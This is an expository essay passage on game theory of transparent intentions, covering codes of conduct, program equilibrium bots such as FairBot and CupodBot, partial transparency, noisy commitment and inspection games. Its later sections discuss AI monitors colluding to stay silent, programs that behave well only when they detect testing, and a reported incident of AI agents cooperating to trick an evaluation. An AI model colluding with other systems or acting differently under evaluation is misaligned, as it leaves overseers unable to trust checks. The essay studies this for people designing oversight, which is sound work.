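Waiting is impossible if a partner can end the relationship. Suppose two owners of a firm can each leave at any time with a fixed share. If they leave together, both pay the cost of winding up the firm, which matters less to them the later they pay it. If one leaves first, that owner pays nothing and the other gets nothing. Both would gain by agreeing to leave together at a late date, but each would gain more by leaving alone at once. The record can't deter this, because the game ends as soon as somebody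 leaves. Block proves that if the readings arrive after the first round, both owners leave immediately in every equilibrium, however accurate the readings are. Readings that arrive before the first decision can support a later exit if they are accurate enough.

The two kinds of game also differ when one player gets a reading before the other. In repeated games, cooperation survives as long as both players have their readings by the last round. In the firm example, both owners leave at once even if one can read the other from the start, because the owner who can't yet read the other can't deter an early exit.

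### When only some players can read the others

In a larger group, people may know the intentions of only a few close associates. Block and Levine (2016), in *A folk theorem with codes of conduct and communication*, study a one-shot game in which some players receive perfect readings of certain others, then everyone makes a public announcement at the same time, and then they all act. The announcements have no direct effect on payoffs, and nobody can verify them.

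Imagine five gardeners who share a water tank and stand in a circle, so that each can read the intentions of only the two next to them. If one plans to take too much water, both neighbours announce it and the group withholds her share. She might accuse one of them in return, but she would still face two accusations to that neighbour's one. If only one person could read her, the group would hear two people accusing each other and wouldn't know whom to punish.

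Block and Levine prove that two such observers per player are enough for the group to sustain any outcome of the underlying game that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others could force on them. Players report truthfully because the code also covers what they announce. A player who plans to lie is using a different code, and two others can see this.

The proof assumes perfect readings. If readings could be wrong, a second observer could also make a warning stronger evidence of cheating. Suppose each observer has a false alarm rate of f = 0.05 and a hit rate of h = 0.5, their errors are independent, and the group punishes only when both report a warning. The false alarm rate falls to 0.0025 and the hit rate to 0.25, so a joint warning is 100 times as likely for a cheat as for an honest player, compared with 10 times for a single warning.

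Reports can also carry information from one relationship to the next. In an example from Block and Levine's 2012 version, people live for three periods. The young can give a gift to a middle-aged partner, and the old can report, at a small cost, how that partner behaved when young. No one can reward or punish the old afterwards, so without readings they would never report. But if young people can sometimes tell that a middle-aged partner doesn't intend to report later, they can withhold the gift. Reporting is then worthwhile if h − f is at least the cost of a report divided by the net gain from giving one gift and receiving another. If a gift costs 1 point and is worth 5, and a report costs 0.1, a difference of 0.025 between the two rates is enough.

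## Programs that read each other, fully or in part

People who inspect each other's intentions can misread them or change their minds afterward. Computer programs can avoid both problems because the text a partner reads can be the same text the computer runs. The mathematician John von Neumann described this double role in the 1940s. A program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare with their own.

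In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) describes a game in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program can read the text of the others, and its output becomes its player's action. A *program equilibrium* is a set of programs, one per player, in which no player can gain by submitting a different program.

### Cooperating with exact copies

In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can submit the program "if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise defect". The programs match, so both cooperate and each player gets 5. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program defects, and the player who deviated gets at most 1. This works even in a single round, where no one can be punished later.

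Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can support much more than mutual cooperation. In any game, they can support every outcome the players could produce by acting independently, as long as it gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others could force on them. For example, a shared text could make A always cooperate and B defect a tenth of the time, so that A averages 4.5 and B 5.1. A would accept this because a different program would earn it at most 1.

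Models of programs that read each other also deal with pairs of rules that have no consistent result, such as "do the same as the other" against "do the opposite". If each program had to work out the other's action first, neither would finish. Tennenholtz allows only programs that always finish, and other models treat a program that never finishes as defecting.

R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 had already found the same solution for the prisoner's dilemma. In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues call the program CliqueBot because it cooperates only within a clique of identical programs. They note that Howard wrote his version in the programming language BASIC and McAfee wrote his as a formula of mathematical logic. The two programs would therefore have defected against each other.

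Much smaller differences have the same effect. In an interview with Filan (2026), *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld gave the example of an extra space. Another example is writing "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate", which puts the same rule in a different order. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that this could easily happen to authors from different communities.

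CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so it never cooperates with a program that defects against it, and its hit rate is 1. Its false alarm rate is 0 among exact copies but 1 among all other programs that would cooperate with it. Players can agree on a program text beforehand or include a list of acceptable programs, but then each author has to anticipate what the others will write.

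Programs can fool looser comparisons of the text by imitation. Oesterheld recalled an early tournament in which many programs looked for particular words in their opponent's code. As he remembered it, the winner contained such words and defected anyway, much as a defector with a green beard can exploit those who cooperate with anyone who has one.

### Cooperating only on proof

The behaviour of the partner's code matters more than how it is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot, which Vladimir Slepnev had first analysed. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that its partner will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. The proofs start from Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. These axioms are enough because every program can be coded as a number,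 so a claim about what a program does becomes a claim about numbers.

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, because the proof is easy. It defects against DefectBot, which always defects, because no such proof exists if the axioms are *sound*, meaning that everything they prove is true.

When FairBot meets another FairBot, the task looks circular, because each cooperates only after proving that the other will. One might expect both searches to fail. They succeed because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955:

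If a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S.

Call the two programs F and G. Let A be the statement "F cooperates with G" and B the statement "G cooperates with F". LaVictoire and colleagues argue as follows.

1. If B is provable, F finds the proof and cooperates, so A is true.
2. If A is provable, G finds the proof and cooperates, so B is true.
3. A proof of "A and B" provides a proof of each. So if "A and B" is provable, "A and B" is true.
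4. This reasoning uses only the code of the two programs, so the axioms can prove the conclusion of step 3.
5. By Löb's theorem, the axioms can therefore prove "A and B".
6. F finds the proof of B, G finds the proof of A, and both cooperate.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to its own provability. Let L be the sentence "if L is provable, then S is true". Suppose L has a proof. The system can then prove both what L states and that L is provable, so it can prove S. By the theorem's assumption, S is then true. So if L is provable, S is true, which is what L states. This argument is therefore a proof of L, and S follows. The system can carry out each step itself. The proof is finite, so neither FairBot has to trace an endless chain of predictions about predictions.

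The programs cooperate because they try to prove cooperation. CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection") instead cooperates by default and defects only if it can prove that its partner will defect. Yet two CupodBots defect against each other, by the same six steps with "defects" in place of "cooperates". Each has correctly proved that the other will defect, so neither makes a mistake, but both get 1 instead of 5. Cooperation therefore depends on what the players do with their readings, even when those readings are infallible.

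A real program has to stop searching for proofs at some point. Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that FairBots still cooperate when the length of the proofs they consider is limited, provided the limit is high enough. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved this again in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* for a fully specified proof system, and used the proof-checking software Lean to verify every step. Their proof doesn't establish how high the limit has to be. They also consider the search impractical to run, so they derive the programs' behavior mathematically.

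### When the search finds nothing

If its proof system is sound, FairBot never finds a proof that a defector will cooperate. If we count a failed search as a flag, its hit rate h is therefore 1, whatever the partner's code looks like. This removes the obstacle that Gauthier's constrained maximisers faced when they were rare. With h = 1, they would lose nothing to impostors and would do better than straightforward maximisers at any population share above zero, as long as they sometimes recognised each other.

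The false alarm rate can still be high. A failed search shows only that there is no proof of cooperation within the length limit; it doesn't prove defection. Duclaux and colleagues found that when FairBot, which they call DupocBot, plays CupodBot with the same limit, FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. FairBot gets 6 and CupodBot gets 0. Critch and two colleagues had listed this match as an open problem in 2022.

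The proof relies on a symmetry in Duclaux and colleagues' proof system, which treats the terms for "cooperate" and "defect" alike. Swapping the terms throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length, and swapping them in FairBot's code gives CupodBot. The two programs' proof searches therefore either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, FairBot would have proved that CupodBot cooperates, but CupodBot would have defected, which is impossible in a sound system. So both searches fail, and each program takes its default action.

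In this match, FairBot raises a false alarm about a cooperator, while CupodBot misses a defector. CupodBot can't raise a false alarm, since it defects only on proof of defection, and FairBot can't miss a defector. The result holds at every length limit, so a longer search wouldn't help, but the proof of this result covers only systems with this symmetry.

Players can't reduce these errors by pooling several readings, as they could with noise in a till balance or a market price, because the same two programs produce the same result every time. The errors also hurt only one side. FairBot earns a point more than it would from mutual cooperation, so its author has no selfish reason to improve the search. CupodBot's author gets 0 and would get 5 by submitting FairBot instead. It's therefore up to those who want to cooperate to write code that others can prove will cooperate.

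Even experts can misjudge a program when they have its full code. Critch and his colleagues described a program that defects if it can prove the statement "if I cooperate, you will defect", and stated that it cooperates with CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues show that it defects against every program if its limit on proof length is high enough. If the program found a proof, it would defect, and the statement would be true because the program doesn't cooperate. Because a proof would make the statement true, Löb's theorem implies that a proof exists.

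Some partners cooperate only because a particular search fails. To prove that they will cooperate, FairBot has to prove that the search fails, which can take more space than FairBot has. A program might look for a proof that it will itself defect, cooperate if it finds one and defect otherwise. Finding a proof would make the proved statement false, so a sound search finds nothing and the program defects. It is then true that the program defects, but no proof of this fits within the program's own limit. Duclaux and colleagues can't decide some cases, and they trace these to an open question in logic about how long it takes to prove that no proof up to a given length contains a contradiction.

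### Running the partner's code

A program can also find out what its partner will do by running the partner's code. But if both programs start by simulating each other, neither finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program that cooperates without simulating anything with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates how its partner would play against it and copies that move.

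When two such programs meet, each simulation contains another, but every level has probability ε of ending the chain. With ε = 0.05, the chain has 20 levels on average. The innermost program cooperates and each level above copies it, so both players always cooperate. Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat, with a simulated encounter in place of the previous round.

A partner who always defects meets cooperation with probability ε and so averages 1 + 5ε, which is no more than 5 as long as ε is at most 0.8. The simulating program always cooperates with a partner that always cooperates with it, so f = 0. It defects against a steady defector with probability 1 − ε, so h = 1 − ε. Allowing a few misses lets the program finish in finite time. The condition on ε means that h must be at least 1/5, the same threshold as for one-shot readings that can fail but not mislead.

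### Whether different cooperators recognise each other

Unlike CliqueBots, FairBots cooperate with each other even if they are written in different programming languages. LaVictoire and colleagues show that FairBots don't need the same axioms either, provided their proof systems share enough basic reasoning for the Löb argument to work.

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, although it would get 6 by defecting. LaVictoire and colleagues regard this as a waste, arguing that many things could be described as unconditional cooperators, such as a cold virus that doesn't mutate into something worse, and that nobody feels obliged to repay them. Their alternative, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove that its partner will cooperate with it and that the partner defects against DefectBot. The second proof needs the extra axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, since it often involves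 showing that a search fails.

PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues prove that a program of this logical type that achieves mutual cooperation with FairBot must also cooperate with CooperateBot, unless it tests how its partner acts toward a third program. PrudentBot is thus designed to defect against some harmless partners. This could help a population of cooperators protect itself, because unconditional cooperators make defection more profitable.

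Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, asked whether programs built on such different principles cooperate with each other. He considered FairBot, PrudentBot, the simulating program, and a program that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its partner's. With suitable settings, every pair of these four cooperates and forms an equilibrium, but CliqueBot cooperates with none of them.

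FairBot and the simulating program show why. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the simulating program will cooperate, and the simulating program cooperates if FairBot does. A proof that the simulating program cooperates would therefore lead it to cooperate, and, again by Löb's theorem, such a proof exists.

Whether PrudentBot cooperates with the simulating program depends on the settings. The simulating program sometimes cooperates outright, so PrudentBot can only require proof that the program defects against DefectBot with at least a certain probability. With ε = 0.05, the simulating program defects against DefectBot 95% of the time. PrudentBot therefore cooperates if it requires 90%, but defects if it requires 99%, in which case the simulating program also defects against PrudentBot 95% of the time.

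These four programs were all designed to cooperate without relying on exact copies, so their compatibility is weak evidence about arbitrary code. CupodBot also cooperates by default, and FairBot fails to recognise it. Oesterheld told Filan that robustness in this field is still an intuitive idea that researchers have not formalised as an equilibrium concept. It's unclear, for instance, how severely a program should respond to a partner that cooperates 95% of the time.

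### Reading only part of the code

Oesterheld thinks games between programs could be a fairly literal model of AI systems that different parties deploy. For example, a charity could publish the code that decides which other charities it supports, or keep it secret. There are many options in between. A company might let others put questions to its AI model without showing them how the model works, or reveal only which model family it belongs to.

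Duclaux and colleagues studied partial transparency with a library of eight programs.

| Program | Rule |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always cooperates |
| DefectBot | Always defects |
| FairBot | Defects unless it can prove that the partner cooperates |
| CupodBot | Cooperates unless it can prove that the partner defects |
| TitForTatBot | Does what the partner does to CooperateBot |
| DBot | Does the opposite of what the partner does to DefectBot |
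| OBot | Cooperates only with partners that cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | Defects against partners that cooperate with DefectBot; otherwise cooperates with those that cooperate with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors them |

Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. A lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets −1. Cooperating therefore lowers a player's own payoff by 1 point, as in the game with payoffs 5, 1, 6 and 0, but raises the partner's by 3 points instead of 5.

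The researchers first let the programs read each other completely. Mutual defection was still an equilibrium, but so was full cooperation. In a third kind of equilibrium, both players cooperated 61% of the time. To see which equilibrium a population would reach, the researchers simulated 1,000 populations with random starting mixtures, in which programs that earned more than average became more common. All 1,000 ended in full cooperation.

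FairBot survived in every population, usually alongside CooperateBot and TitForTatBot. A population can contain many CooperateBots if there are enough FairBots to keep defectors from scoring higher than cooperators. If two thirds are CooperateBots and the rest are FairBots, a defector gets 3 from each CooperateBot and 0 from each FairBot, which averages 2, the same as a cooperator gets.

Under partial transparency, a program receives a probability for each of the eight programs instead of its partner's code. The partner's actual program has the highest probability, and less similar programs have lower ones. The receiving program works out how it would treat each candidate, adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total reaches a fixed level, called its *caution*. A program with a caution of 0.8 cooperates only if there is at least an 80% probability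 that its partner is one it would cooperate with.

This removes the guarantee that FairBot never cooperates with a defector. Its proofs are still sound, but they are about the candidate programs, and its actual partner may not be one of those it has proved will cooperate.

The researchers defined similarity either by behaviour, counting how many of the eight programs the two candidates treat differently, or by the structure of the candidates' code. In both cases, the level of transparency is the share of the initial uncertainty about the partner's identity that the reading removes on average. At a level of 0.48, the remaining uncertainty is about the same as in a choice between three equally likely programs.

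| Caution | Lowest transparency for full cooperation, comparing behaviour | Lowest transparency for full cooperation, comparing code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Cooperation appears suddenly as transparency increases. With a caution of 0.8 and behavioural similarity, every equilibrium is mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation becomes an equilibrium and every simulated population reaches it. The jump is possible because a given partner always produces the same probabilities, so each pair of programs always plays the same way. Raising transparency changes nothing until it pushes some program's total over its caution level. For the same reason, players can cooperate without loss while much of the uncertainty remains, whereas random false alarms would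 lower their payoffs in every round.

If programs require certainty before they cooperate, only full transparency is enough. At any lower level, reading a partner leaves every program in the library with at least a small probability, so it never completely rules out a defector. Cooperative programs that require certainty will therefore defect against each other, however small the remaining doubt.

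### How far the thresholds can be trusted

More transparency makes full cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level. Some partly cooperative equilibria also existed below the thresholds. With behavioural similarity and a caution of 0.8, for example, they existed between transparency levels of 0.13 and 0.15. The simulated populations in that range never settled, but cycled among four programs and averaged about 20% mutual cooperation. Similar narrow ranges appeared at cautions of 0.7 and 0.9.

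The results also depend on which programs are available. Duclaux and colleagues repeated the full-transparency analysis with three other libraries. In two of them, every population reached full cooperation. In the third, which added two programs to the original eight, 97.5% did. One of the added programs cooperates with everyone except FairBot, so it helps DefectBot and hurts FairBot. The researchers don't report partial-transparency thresholds for these libraries, so a figure such as 0.48 applies only to the original eight programs.

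The open question about proof length leaves two of the 36 possible pairings undecided, FairBot with DBot and FairBot with EBot. In both, FairBot would have to prove that one of its own searches fails. The thresholds assume that these proofs don't fit within the limit, so FairBot defects while its partner cooperates. If the proofs do fit, both sides cooperate. In that case, 95.9% of populations reach full cooperation under full transparency, rather than all of them. Under partial transparency, there is no longer a single threshold. At the higher levels of caution, full cooperation also becomes an equilibrium over some ranges of low transparency, disappears as transparency rises, and returns later.

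### Deviations that leave no trace

A player may see much of a partner's program and still be unable to tell what it will do. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has *undetectable deviations* if, for any program and any action the player might choose, there is another program that looks exactly the same to the partner but takes that action. They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, inspection does not change the outcomes of equilibria in which neither player randomises over programs. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

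Suppose A and B submit programs that cooperate with each other. A could replace its program with one that defects but looks the same to B's program. B's program receives the same information as before, so it still cooperates, and A gets 6 instead of 5. The original programs were therefore not an equilibrium.

It's enough for one player to have this option. If A can deviate without detection, A defects in any such equilibrium, so B would get 0 by cooperating and at least 1 by submitting DefectBot. In terms of error rates, a deviation is undetectable when h equals f. Block and Levine's theorem on weak readings excludes this case by assumption.

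Duclaux and colleagues give the example of black-box testing, in which B can't read A's program but can run it on some test cases. If the program can detect that it's being tested, it can cooperate in every test and defect in the real encounter, so no number of tests can rule out defection.

The result is very different if A's program can't tell a test from the real encounter. Suppose B runs one test and cooperates only if A's program does. If A's program defects with probability p each time, A averages

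(1 − p)(5 + p) + p × p = 5 − 4p.

A does best with p = 0. One test is therefore enough to deter defection, as long as the program can't distinguish the test from a real interaction. Duclaux and colleagues link this to the concern that AI systems may recognise when someone is evaluating them.

Under full transparency, every deviation can be detected, because two different programs never look the same. Under partial transparency, a reader can see a large part of a program and still miss the few lines that determine what it does in the real encounter. The level of transparency in the eight-program study measures how much a reading reveals about the partner's identity on average, not whether it would reveal a particular change to the partner's program.

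### When cooperation is collusion

The two players in a prisoner's dilemma benefit from cooperating, but others may not, as when members of a cartel cooperate at their customers' expense. Duclaux and colleagues worry about something similar with AI systems meant to check each other, for instance by debating or monitoring each other's work. If each system gains by reporting the other but both prefer that neither reports, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If they cooperate, both keep quiet, and the people relying on the checks learn nothing.

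In such a setting, designers would want to keep transparency below the threshold for cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues suggest that designers should control what AI systems can learn about each other. But even in their model, less visibility isn't always safer, because partial cooperation occurs in narrow windows and full cooperation is possible at low transparency.

They expect large language models to cooperate more as the models learn more about each other, but they tested only small programs with fixed rules. They motivate the work with reports of a 2026 incident in which AI agents at OpenAI worked together to trick an evaluation. Some agents ended their own runs to obtain information for others. The incident shows that AI agents can cooperate to their own detriment, but not that they did so because they could read each other's code or intentions.

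By the theorem on undetectable deviations, a promise between two AI systems to keep quiet can't be an equilibrium if each can report the other without giving any sign of it beforehand. People who want AI systems to cooperate with each other need to make such deviations visible, but those who rely on the systems to report misconduct should keep the deviations hidden.

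## Why nearly perfect inspection can still fail

Suppose A can honour a deal or exploit it, and B gets a reading of A's intention before deciding whether to accept. If B accepts, both get 5 when A honours the deal, but A gets 6 and B gets 0 when A exploits it. If B refuses, both get 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, except that B cannot exploit A. B's reading is almost perfect, with f = 0.01 and h = 0.99, but whether it deters A depends on what B does after a warning.

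### Warnings that nobody believes

If B is certain that A will honour the deal, B takes any warning for a false alarm and accepts anyway. A can then exploit the deal and get 6. So B can't be certain of A in equilibrium unless f is exactly zero. In the only equilibrium without randomisation, A plans to exploit the deal and B always refuses, even after a clean reading, which B takes for a miss.

*Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) concludes that even slight noise in what the follower sees eliminates a firm's advantage from moving first. *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) sets out Bagwell's example. The leader can commit, which lowers its payoff by 1 point whatever the follower does. The leader gains 2 points if the follower gives way, but the follower wants to give way only if the leader has committed. When the follower sees the leader's move perfectly,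 the leader commits and gets 5 points. When the follower sees it with 99% accuracy, the only equilibrium in pure strategies is the one they would play if they moved at the same time, and the leader gets 4 points.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that the conclusion depends on ignoring mixed strategies. Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the outcome under perfect observation when the noise is small. In his example, the leader commits 99% of the time if the signal is 99% accurate. Turocy calculated that an equilibrium with frequent commitment exists as long as the accuracy is at least 75%.

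The same remedy works for A and B. A has to exploit some deals, so that B has a reason to take warnings seriously. B is indifferent between accepting and refusing when a flagged A has a one in five chance of honouring the deal. By Bayes' rule, this happens when A exploits a share

d = 4f/(h + 4f)

of deals. B, in turn, has to refuse often enough after a warning to make A indifferent, which means refusing after a share 1/(5h − 4f) of warnings. Players with fixed codes of conduct would need to act on the same share of warnings to deter defection in a single prisoner's dilemma.

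| f | h | Deals A exploits | Warnings B acts on | A's average | B's average | B's average with a fixed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 4% | 20% | 4.99 | 4.81 | 4.99 |
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 18% | 23% | 4.95 | 4.09 | 4.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 33% | 28% | 4.89 | 3.33 | 4.89 |

Mixed strategies therefore keep most of the value of a very accurate reading, but B takes nearly all of the remaining loss. With f = 0.1 and h = 0.8, A exploits one deal in three and loses almost nothing by doing so.

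The last column shows what B would get by fixing the response to warnings in advance. If B is bound to refuse after slightly more than 28% of warnings and A knows this, A does best to honour every deal. Every warning is then a false alarm, so B would rather not refuse, but B can no longer change the response. Block and Levine's model avoids Bagwell's problem in the same way, because players can't change their codes after a reading. A player who planned to ignore warnings would be using a different code and would be more likely to set off the partner's warning. A program can be bound in this way, but a person who is free to reconsider after seeing a warning still faces Bagwell's problem.

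B may also stay willing to act on warnings if some partners exploit every deal whatever the consequences. With f = 0.01 and h = 0.99, it is enough if 4% of B's partners do this. B then does best to refuse after every warning, and the other partners do best to honour their deals.

### What people do with a slightly noisy signal

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested Bagwell's claim with economics students in Berlin, using payoffs with the same structure as in his example. When the signal was perfect, second movers received the first mover's decision sheet. In the noisy treatments, each first mover wrote a choice on a sticker inside an envelope, then drew one of 100 numbered chips. The chip determined whether the experimenters wrote the true choice or the false one on the outside, which was all the second mover saw before responding. Players kept their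 roles but never met the same partner twice.

| Accuracy of the signal | First movers who committed, first round | First movers who committed, last round |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (five rounds) | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 99% (five rounds) | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 90% (five rounds) | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 90% (ten rounds) | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Inexperienced players behaved somewhat as Bagwell predicted when the noise was easy to notice. With practice, they moved towards commitment instead. Second movers gave way in 196 of the 212 cases in which the signal showed a commitment, about as often as those who saw the commitment itself. Huck and Müller conclude that second movers tend to treat the signal as the action, and that first movers learn to rely on this. They suspect that boredom led subjects with a perfect signal to commit less often in later rounds.

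The results are consistent with van Damme and Hurkens's equilibrium, but too few second movers saw a signal of no commitment to show whether they randomised as that equilibrium requires. They may instead have believed what was on the envelope. Theory also does not guarantee that learning leads to commitment. Oechssler and Schlag (2001) analysed the noisy game with many models of learning and evolution, and found that almost all allow the equilibrium in which the first mover has no advantage.

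With several leaders and followers, noise can also remove some equilibria and leave others. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) shows that at least one equilibrium outcome of the game without noise approximately survives when the noise is small, except in games whose payoffs contain special coincidences. The surviving outcome may not be the one the players hoped for.

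### When neither player knows what the other saw

In repeated dealings, A can't see what B's inspection of A showed. Suppose A and B play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly with δ = 0.9. After each round, each gets a private signal of whether the other meant to cooperate, again with f = 0.01 and h = 0.99 and with independent errors. Both follow grim trigger. After the first round, A gets a warning that B meant to defect.

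As in Kandori's account of private signals, A knows that the warning is false and that B, who probably got a clean reading, expects to keep cooperating. If A starts to punish, as the rule requires, A can expect a discounted total of about 15 points from the remaining rounds, compared with about 44 if A ignores the warning and otherwise follows the rule. More accurate readings strengthen A's incentive to ignore the warning. As the error rate approaches zero, the value of ignoring it rises to 50, while the value of punishing stays at about 15.

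The problem also arises outside grim trigger. Bhaskar and van Damme (1997) studied two traders who send each other goods that may deteriorate on the way. Each trader knows what they sent and what they received, but not what the other sent or received. A single round of this trade has more than one equilibrium, so the traders could normally cooperate in the first of two rounds by threatening to play the worse equilibrium in the second. With private signals, they can sustain some cooperation, but only in an equilibrium in mixed strategies.

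### Making a warning worth believing

*Efficiency in repeated prisoner's dilemma with private monitoring* (Sekiguchi, 1997) showed that almost full cooperation is possible if players are patient and errors are rare, for prisoner's dilemmas whose payoffs meet a certain condition. In Sekiguchi's construction, each player begins by choosing at random between grim trigger and permanent defection, and chooses permanent defection with low probability. A then has a reason to punish after a first-round warning, because the partner may be a real defector, and after a later warning, because the partner may have already started to punish in response to a false alarm.

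Very patient players would still be reluctant to stop cooperating, because the relationship is worth so much to them. At δ = 0.9, A prefers to keep cooperating if there is more than about a 3% chance that B is still cooperating. The players can avoid this problem by splitting the relationship into, for example, 15 separate games. They could treat rounds 1, 16, 31 and so on as one game, rounds 2, 17, 32 and so on as another, and ignore in each game what happens in the other 14. The next round of the same game then has a weight of only 0.9¹⁵, or about 0.21, just above the minimum for grim trigger.

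With the error rates above, each player then starts each of the 15 games with permanent defection about 1.1% of the time. They average 4.93 points per round, compared with 4.99 under an equally accurate public signal. The loss is small, but the players have to keep 15 separate records, start some games by defecting for no visible reason, and never let a betrayal in one game affect the next day's play in another.

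Obara (1999) found that the same mixture of grim trigger and permanent defection can also achieve almost full cooperation in larger groups if private monitoring is almost perfect and discount factors fall within some range.

### Forgetting old disagreements

Private readings cause less trouble if they nearly always agree. Suppose A and B read the same monthly report, and each misreads it one time in a thousand. If A sees an alarm, B has almost certainly seen it too, so A is right to punish at first.

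But grim trigger requires A to keep punishing forever, and later reports may change A's mind. Suppose the probability of a good report is 0.2 if only one player is defecting and 0.1 if both are. A sees an alarm, starts to defect, and then sees one good report after another. Each good report doubles the odds that B missed the alarm and is still cooperating. After ten in a row, A thinks B is about as likely as not to be still cooperating, and does better to return to cooperation. If misreadings are rarer, A still reaches this conclusion, but after a longer run of good reports.

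Mailath and Morris (2002), in *Repeated games with almost-public monitoring*, found that grim trigger often fails for this kind of reason, however closely the private signals resemble a public one. Equilibria survive if players' strategies depend only on a limited stretch of the past, a property called *bounded recall*. *Folk Theorems with Bounded Recall* defines such a strategy as one that gives the same instruction after any two histories that agree in the last L rounds. If A and B have read the last L reports alike, they agree on what to do next, even if one of them misread an earlier report.

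Mailath and Morris show in *Coordination failure in repeated games with almost-public monitoring* (2006) that bounded recall is essentially the only kind of behaviour that can coordinate play in this way. It requires players to disregard an old betrayal completely, even one they are sure about. Their readings must also agree almost all the time, so bounded recall wouldn't help two people who each guess independently at the other's intentions.

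### Strategies that make beliefs irrelevant

Players can also choose strategies that work whatever they believe about each other's readings. With δ = 0.9, f = 0.01 and h = 0.99, each player can always cooperate after a clean reading and withhold cooperation after 22.7% of warnings. This is generous tit-for-tat at its limit, adjusted for observation errors. At this rate, both players are again indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so neither needs to work out what the other has seen. The average payoff is 4.99, the same as with a public signal.

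In 2002, Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki, and separately Michele Piccione, used equilibria of this kind to show that patient players in a prisoner's dilemma can sustain a wide range of outcomes. Heller notes that they assumed almost perfect monitoring. In 2006, Johannes Hörner and Wojciech Olszewski extended the idea to almost all finite games with nearly perfect private monitoring. Their players divide time into long blocks. At the start of each block, each player is indifferent between a plan that rewards the partner and one that punishes them, and chooses based on what happened in the previous block.

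A player who follows such a strategy in the prisoner's dilemma controls the partner's average payoff. In the example, the partner averages 4.99 whatever they do. Hao, Rong and Zhou (2014), in *Extortion under Uncertainty*, call this *pinning* the partner's payoff, and show that it is still possible when observation is noisy, though harder as the noise grows. With the payoffs used here, pinning requires h − f to be at least 1/(5δ). If the difference is smaller, even withholding cooperation after every warning lowers a defector's payoff too little to offset the gain from defecting.

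These strategies need little memory, but their probabilities must be exact. If B withholds cooperation after 20% of warnings instead of 22.7%, A does best to defect every time. If B does so after 25%, A does best to cooperate every time and to ignore warnings about B. B needs to know the payoffs, the discount factor and both error rates to find the right figure, and even then has no positive reason to use it. Block and Levine object that equilibria built on "elaborately calibrated indifference" are hard to play and unlikely to occur in practice. Their own theorem avoids this indifference, but it requires that players receive a weak signal of each other's code of conduct before they start.

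### When looking costs something

Even a flawless inspection is useless if nobody carries it out. Suppose a company can pay c to check a contractor's work before using it. A contractor who cuts corners gains g if the company doesn't check and pays a penalty F if it does. The company loses L if it misses a violation, but only the cost of the check if it catches one.

If the company always checked, the contractor would never cut corners, and the company would be wasting its money. If it never checked, the contractor would always cut corners. So both have to randomise. When the company checks with probability p, cutting corners earns the contractor (1 − p)g − pF on average. This is zero when

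p = g/(g + F).

When the contractor cuts corners with probability v, not checking costs the company vL and checking costs c. The two are equal when

v = c/L.

With g = 1, F = 4, L = 5 and c = 0.25, the company checks 20% of the time and the contractor cuts corners 5% of the time.

| Change | Share of jobs checked | Share with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 5% |
| Penalty F raised from 4 to 9 | 10% | 5% |
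| Cost c of a check halved | 20% | 2.5% |
| Loss L doubled | 20% | 2.5% |

In this equilibrium, each side's behaviour depends on the other side's payoffs. If the penalty is heavier, the company checks less often, until the contractor is as tempted as before, so violations don't fall. Cheaper checks do reduce violations, because the company is then willing to check even when it thinks a violation is unlikely.

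Here too, the company would benefit from commitment. It loses an average of 0.25 points per job, 0.05 from checks and 0.2 from missed violations. If it could bind itself to check slightly more than 20% of jobs, the contractor would stop cutting corners and the company would lose only about 0.05. An independent inspector with a fixed quota could provide this commitment, as long as the company couldn't cancel the checks once the contractor's record looked clean.

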